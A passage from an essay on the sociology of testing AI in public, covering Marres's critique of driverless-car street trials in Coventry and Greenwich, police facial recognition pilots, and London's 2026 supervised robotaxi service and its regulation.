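The rest of the disagreement comes from the word "test". It can mean examining something, as when an optician tests someone's eyesight, or putting it under strain, as when a delayed train tests a passenger's patience. Marres and Stark often use the second sense, and they say that what defines a situation sociologically is that it is "testing". When Marres denies that the street trials tested society, she is using the first. The Greenwich trial could strain relations between cyclists and other users of the path without anyone examining those relations. By 2025, Marres was using both senses together, writing that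 trials do "double duty as tests of society" although they still have social deficits.

If the wider sense counts anything that strains people's relations as a test of society, then roadworks are one too, and applying the term to street trials reveals little about driverless cars in particular. The wider sense is still useful for deciding where to look, and Marres and Stark's best example shows how to get from an effect to an inquiry.

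In the 1950s, American nuclear tests in the atmosphere released strontium-90, a radioactive substance that builds up in bone. The tests were designed to study weapons, so their effects on children had to be investigated separately. In December 1958 a group of scientists and citizens in St Louis announced that it would collect baby teeth. Parents sent in almost 15,000 in the first year, each with a card giving the child's date of birth, where the child lived and whether the child had been breast-fed. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, reported in 1961 that the teeth of children born in 1954 held four times as much strontium-90 as those of children born in 1951. The weapons tests could not have shown this increase, because they were not set up to study children or compare them.

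The people of St Louis acted without waiting for the government to rewrite its protocol. Residents near a street trial could likewise do their own counting, with less equipment. Marres and Stark warn that such counter-tests have become difficult and that experts dominate them, but they are thinking mainly of online platforms, where a company can shut researchers out. Anyone can stand beside a public path and count cyclists. But to show that a trial had driven some cyclists away, residents would need a count from before it began, and the media embargoes in Coventry and Milton Keynes gave residents there no chance to make one.

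## From driverless cars to other AI trials, 2022–2026

By 2022, critics who said that AI leaves out social life needed new arguments. Companies had trained very large models on text and images from the internet, and computer scientists said these models learned from context. On 25 May 2022, Marres discussed such claims online with Philippe Sormani, a researcher in science and technology studies at the University of Lausanne. Marres and Sormani (2023) published an expanded transcript in *Testing ‘AI’*.

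Marres thought that the meaning of "context" had narrowed. When Collins and the computer scientist Percy Liang used the word, she said, they seemed to mean that something similar had occurred before in the training data. She said this left out bodies, objects, the presence of other people and the situations that AI creates. She mentioned an Uber delivery robot that drove into a crime scene, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its surroundings and so produced racist messages after users manipulated it.

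Models have improved much since then, and a current one might well recognise a crime scene. This weakens the robot example but does not answer the complaint about the situations AI creates, because a car that drives perfectly can still change who uses a street.

### Coventry again

Marres then returned to the video of test cars on a fenced-off road in Coventry, which she had used in 2020 to show how the organisers restricted other people. This time she asked where the car's apparent intelligence came from. The French sociologist Louis Quéré had distinguished an artefact from its environment, and both from the situation as people experience it. Marres argued that observers in Coventry credited the car with abilities that came from the whole scene. Cones, a fence and a guard kept people out of the way. The trials also involved upgraded road markings that a machine could detect, and roadside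 units that contained sensors and helped vehicles communicate.

Human drivers need road markings too, so a machine's dependence on its surroundings doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. Marres's more distinctive claim is that the arrangements that helped the car find its way disoriented passers-by, who could not tell what was going on or cross the road as usual. Engineers ask how a machine copes when something goes wrong, but she wanted researchers to ask what problems its arrival causes for other people. The fence is good evidence for her claim about passers-by, but the electronics are not, since nothing in her account suggests that a roadside sensor confused anybody.

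Sormani objected that "a disrupted situation remains a social situation". He practises ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of what they are doing together. He described a passenger on a driverless shuttle bus in Switzerland who was admiring how easily it got through narrow places when it stopped for no apparent reason. The operator remarked that it did this to them every time. The operator already treated the fault as a familiar nuisance, so social life on the bus had not broken down. Sormani thinks researchers should describe how people handle such surprises before deciding which abilities belong to the machine.

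His other example was AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. A documentary produced by AlphaGo's maker, DeepMind, shows staff putting the laptop under the playing table, and the live broadcast did not show the control room. Sormani argues that this staging helped AlphaGo appear to be a player in its own right. The staging doesn't explain how well AlphaGo played, and the same distinction between appearance and ability applies in Coventry. A fence can make a car look more capable than it is, but somebody would have to remove the fence to find out by how much.

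Marres answered only part of this. She defended her interest in who or what supplies the abilities on the grounds that it shows the arrangement could be different. If people credit only the car, it comes to look irreplaceable, but if they also credit the fence, they can ask whether they want the fence. She did not reply directly to the point about disruption, though a definition she used later that afternoon more or less supports it. Following the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, she said that people are in a situation when they can no longer go on in the usual way. By that definition, the fenced road in Coventry was clearly a social situation, because the trial had interrupted people's routine of crossing the road without having to think about it.

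### Scenario and situation

Engineers use scenarios to validate automated vehicles, that is, to check whether a vehicle is fit for its intended use. A scenario is a fully specified case, such as a child on a bike or a van with a birthday cake falling out of the back. Because everything relevant is specified, engineers can run the software on the case and score what it does. Marres has come across databases of many thousands of scenarios.

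Marres uses "situation" to mean an event whose meaning the people in it have not yet settled. She takes this from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who looked for moments when people ask "what is going on here?" and get more than one plausible answer.

The young man at Greenwich who stayed in the middle of the lane while a pod crawled behind him can illustrate the difference between a scenario and a situation. As a scenario, he is a pedestrian who moves at walking pace and doesn't give way, and the pod passes the test if it slows down and keeps its distance. As a situation, the meaning of the encounter is unsettled. He may have been playing with the pod, defending the path, or just in a bad mood. If he was defending the path, the pod could pass the test without addressing his objection.

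An engineer whom Marres interviewed that same month saw part of the difficulty. He told her that recognising crossings and traffic lights was solved long ago, and that the real challenge was modelling other road users, who are "not necessarily totally rational". But he thought they follow statistical regularities, which children learn by watching how vehicles move. He was treating other people's behaviour as something to predict. Marres replied that people on the road work out what happens between them as they go. Engineers can partly address this, for example with software that predicts how a pedestrian will respond when the car itself slows down, but somebody would still have to decide which outcome is good.

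This matters for validation because a score requires a right answer. If reasonable people disagree about what is happening in a case, the testers have to drop it or settle the disagreement themselves beforehand. A high pass rate then means that the system does well on cases whose meaning its designers had already agreed on. Even the description of a case depends on who or what describes it. Carolin Gerlitz, who chaired the conversation, said that her group had looked at data released by Waymo, an American driverless car company, and labelled "interesting situations". Waymo's data picked out pedestrians, cyclists and cars. When the researchers put the images through Google's image-recognition software, they got very different categories.

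Marres considered dividing the work so that engineers would handle the scenarios and sociologists would study the ambiguities. She rejected this because engineers also change streets to suit their machines. She described a "digital road" with no bikes and no variation in speed, where someone has already specified nearly everything that can happen. If sociologists studied only the ambiguities, perhaps neither group would ask whether people want such a road.

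She is right about that, but she doesn't explain what a validation team should do with a situation. The team would still need scenarios for braking tests, but it could also show recordings of awkward encounters to walkers, cyclists and passengers, ask them what went wrong, and publish their disagreements instead of averaging their answers.

### Where does the relevant context end?

Gerlitz asked whether Marres wanted developers to take more context into account and, if so, where they should stop. Her own research centre had been struggling for almost eight years with where to draw a similar boundary.

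Marres began by objecting to a double standard. In 2018 Google's chief executive presented Duplex, an automated assistant, in a supposedly live phone call to a hairdresser, and people treated this as a demonstration of what AI can do. When the chatbot Tay produced racist messages, people called it an ethical problem with how somebody had applied AI. Marres wanted both to count as evidence about AI. She said she wasn't asking all computer scientists to study social interaction, and she admitted that sociologists also have to choose which situations they look at.

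On where to stop, she argued that nobody can know in advance who will matter. People who carry out algorithmic impact assessments, which review a system's possible effects, typically name the affected "community" and the "stakeholders" at the outset. In Coventry, she said, citizen journalists were crucial because they publicised the trial, although Jaguar Land Rover did not recognise them as relevant. This is not her best example, because the caption to her image credits the Coventry Telegraph, a local newspaper, and organisers who impose a media embargo have evidently thought about the press.

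Her general point holds, since people do turn up whom nobody had listed, but a tester with a limited budget can't use it to decide when to stop. Marcus Burkhardt, another participant, asked why the evidence for problems with AI so often consists of anecdotes. Marres called this an excellent question and said that social researchers needed to find ways of studying AI testing "at scale", but she did not yet have a method to offer.

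### "A firm no and yes"

Marres's 2025 article in the journal Mobilities asks the 2020 question again and answers it with "a firm no and yes". This time she had more systematic material, having interviewed twelve British experts on automated vehicles in 2022 and 2023. She compares experts' views with those of residents, artists and researchers who live or work in the West Midlands testbed, where companies can try out vehicles on public roads.

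The "no" comes mainly from the experts. Real-world testing was still centred on the vehicle, and some of them could conceive of testing its social aspects only in a simulator. This is odd, because the usual reason for testing on the street is that real people are there. It is easier to understand from an engineer's position, since a simulator can repeat a dangerous encounter without hurting anybody, but it cannot show what it is like to live on a test route for years. Marres herself took social questions into a simulator in 2016, but she did so to help people think of issues.

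Marres's evidence for the "yes" comes from listening walks with local people. *Coventry Observatory*, an account of later walks along Holyhead Road, explains how these work. Small groups stopped at chosen "hotspots", listened, and recorded what they noticed on worksheets, with a phone app to direct their attention. Marres concludes from her own walks that the tests raise significant challenges for local communities and offer no demonstrable benefits at present.

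People who join a walk about AI will probably notice more of it than their neighbours do, so the walks are a poor guide to how many residents mind. The complaint that the benefits lie in the future is fair here because the people who put up with the tests may not be the ones who benefit later, and nobody asked them to wait, though the same complaint could be made about almost any research.

Marres has since taken this participatory approach beyond cars. *Reciprocity Deficits* (Taylor, Marres and colleagues, 2025) reports on the "AI in the street" project, in which researchers explored streets with local people in Coventry, Cambridge, London, Edinburgh and Logan, Australia. The local people felt "left out of the loop" by systems they often could not identify. For *The Shape-Shifter* (Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, 2026), 35 participants from universities, government, industry, advocacy and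 the arts remodelled public controversies about AI in cardboard and plasticine. They judged the controversies by criteria such as who could take part and whether the problem was solvable.

### Facial recognition

In *How Tech Trials Put Society to the Test*, published in *Theory, Culture & Society* in July 2025, Marres discusses police pilots of facial recognition alongside the vehicle trials. She argues that such trials use society as a test site and also "dismantle the conditions" under which anyone could judge the technology by its effects on social life.

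This goes further than her 2020 argument that the organisers had left out social relations and that a better protocol might include them. She now holds that trials make it harder to carry out an evaluation that includes them at all. The Coventry embargo shows how both could be true, since no later improvement to the protocol could supply the count that residents had been unable to make. Something similar may happen with live facial recognition, in which a camera compares passers-by's faces with a police watchlist. Anyone who sees the camera and takes another street is missing from the results, although their detour is one of the effects.

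Yeung and Li reach a more hopeful conclusion from similar material. In *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* (2025), they compare police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. They think the police tested badly, but they regard real-world testing as valuable because a technology is useful only if it works where people use it, and laboratory tests cannot establish that.

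The Metropolitan Police in London ran ten facial recognition trials between 2016 and 2019, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'*, a summary of Yeung and Li's study. Yeung and Li consider the word "trial" misleading because the police were looking for people they really wanted and made real arrests. The watchlists included people with outstanding arrest warrants as well as broad and vaguely defined categories of other people. The police did not try to assess adverse effects, and the trials produced no clear evidence of operational benefit.

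Yeung and Li distinguish functional performance, such as how accurately the software matches faces, from operational effectiveness, or whether using it achieves something worthwhile. A match alone doesn't give an officer the reasonable suspicion that British law requires before the police may detain someone, and without it people need not answer questions. Officers in the London trials nevertheless tended to presume that they should intervene. Even when the software matched a face correctly, the police could therefore lack lawful grounds to detain the person.

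Yeung and Li propose that testers should have epistemic, ethical and legal responsibilities. Testers would have to state beforehand what a trial is for, what data will count as evidence and how success will be judged. They would also have to protect people from harm, typically obtain participants' informed consent, and respect people's legal rights. The European Union's AI Act already requires prior approval of a testing plan for many high-risk systems. It leaves the details to the European Commission, and Yeung and Li want the Commission to draw on their principles when setting them.

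Drug trials show that their demand for criteria fixed in advance can be reconciled with Marres's view that nobody can know in advance who will matter. Researchers specify the main outcome before they start, which prevents them from picking a flattering one afterwards, but they also record adverse events that nobody expected. The organisers of a street trial could likewise commit to counting cyclists and give anyone affected a way to report something else. Consent is harder to arrange on a street. A patient can decline to join a drug trial, but a camera may already have scanned a passer-by's face by the time they have read a sign about the trial.

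The courts are unlikely to fill the gap. In 2020 judges found South Wales Police's use of facial recognition unlawful, but in 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police by Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom officers had stopped and questioned after the system misidentified him. The force's commissioner called the judgment an "important victory for public safety". The judges did not decide whether the cameras make anyone safer. As Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out, they dealt only with the legal issues Thompson had raised about the force's September 2024 policy.

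### Driverless services in 2026

Yeung and Li note that many countries have special rules for driverless vehicles on the road, which they lack for most AI testing. Britain is changing its rules through the Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in 2024 and which the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects to come fully into force from late 2027. The government brought forward the part on passenger services so that pilots could start sooner. Introducing the plan to Parliament as a minister, Heidi Alexander said in her statement *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that it would help companies run commercial pilots "with paying passengers and no safety driver". The permit regulations took effect on 15 May 2026.

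London's first robotaxi service began on 3 September 2026, when Uber and the British company Wayve started offering rides in electric Fords. Wayve's system drives the cars, with a licensed driver at the wheel who is ready to intervene. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that Transport for London had approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial. The cars have private hire licences, like minicabs, so the law requires a human driver. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no one had yet used the permit route for services without a driver the day after the launch.

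The cars can go anywhere in London except its airports, whereas the Coventry trial used a fenced road. This supports the engineers' side of the earlier argument, since at least some of the restrictions were due to the cars being prototypes. Critics can no longer assume from the trials of 2016 to 2018 that a driverless car needs a cleared street. But the cars still have a human driver, who may step in during encounters that the software would handle badly.

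Uber customers matched with one of the cars can also switch to a conventional ride before it arrives, a choice that other people on the street, such as cyclists, do not have.

Official bodies do pay some attention to people outside the vehicle. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, promised in April that the safety of driverless passenger services would be independently assessed, monitored and enforced. The government also set up an advisory panel on accessibility and published guidance for local authorities and emergency crews, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee went further in *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee includes road danger, congestion and interaction with emergency services among the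 criteria for consenting to driverless services, and also considers what will happen to taxi and minicab drivers.

These are effects on other people, and an elected body has taken them up, which nobody did at Greenwich. But the committee scrutinises transport policy and doesn't run the trial. It isn't clear whether any official evaluation will measure whether the cars lead people to walk or cycle less, or to take other routes. Fifteen cars spread across London are probably too few to detectably change any one street, so the supervised year is a good time to count who uses the streets, before companies bring in larger fleets.
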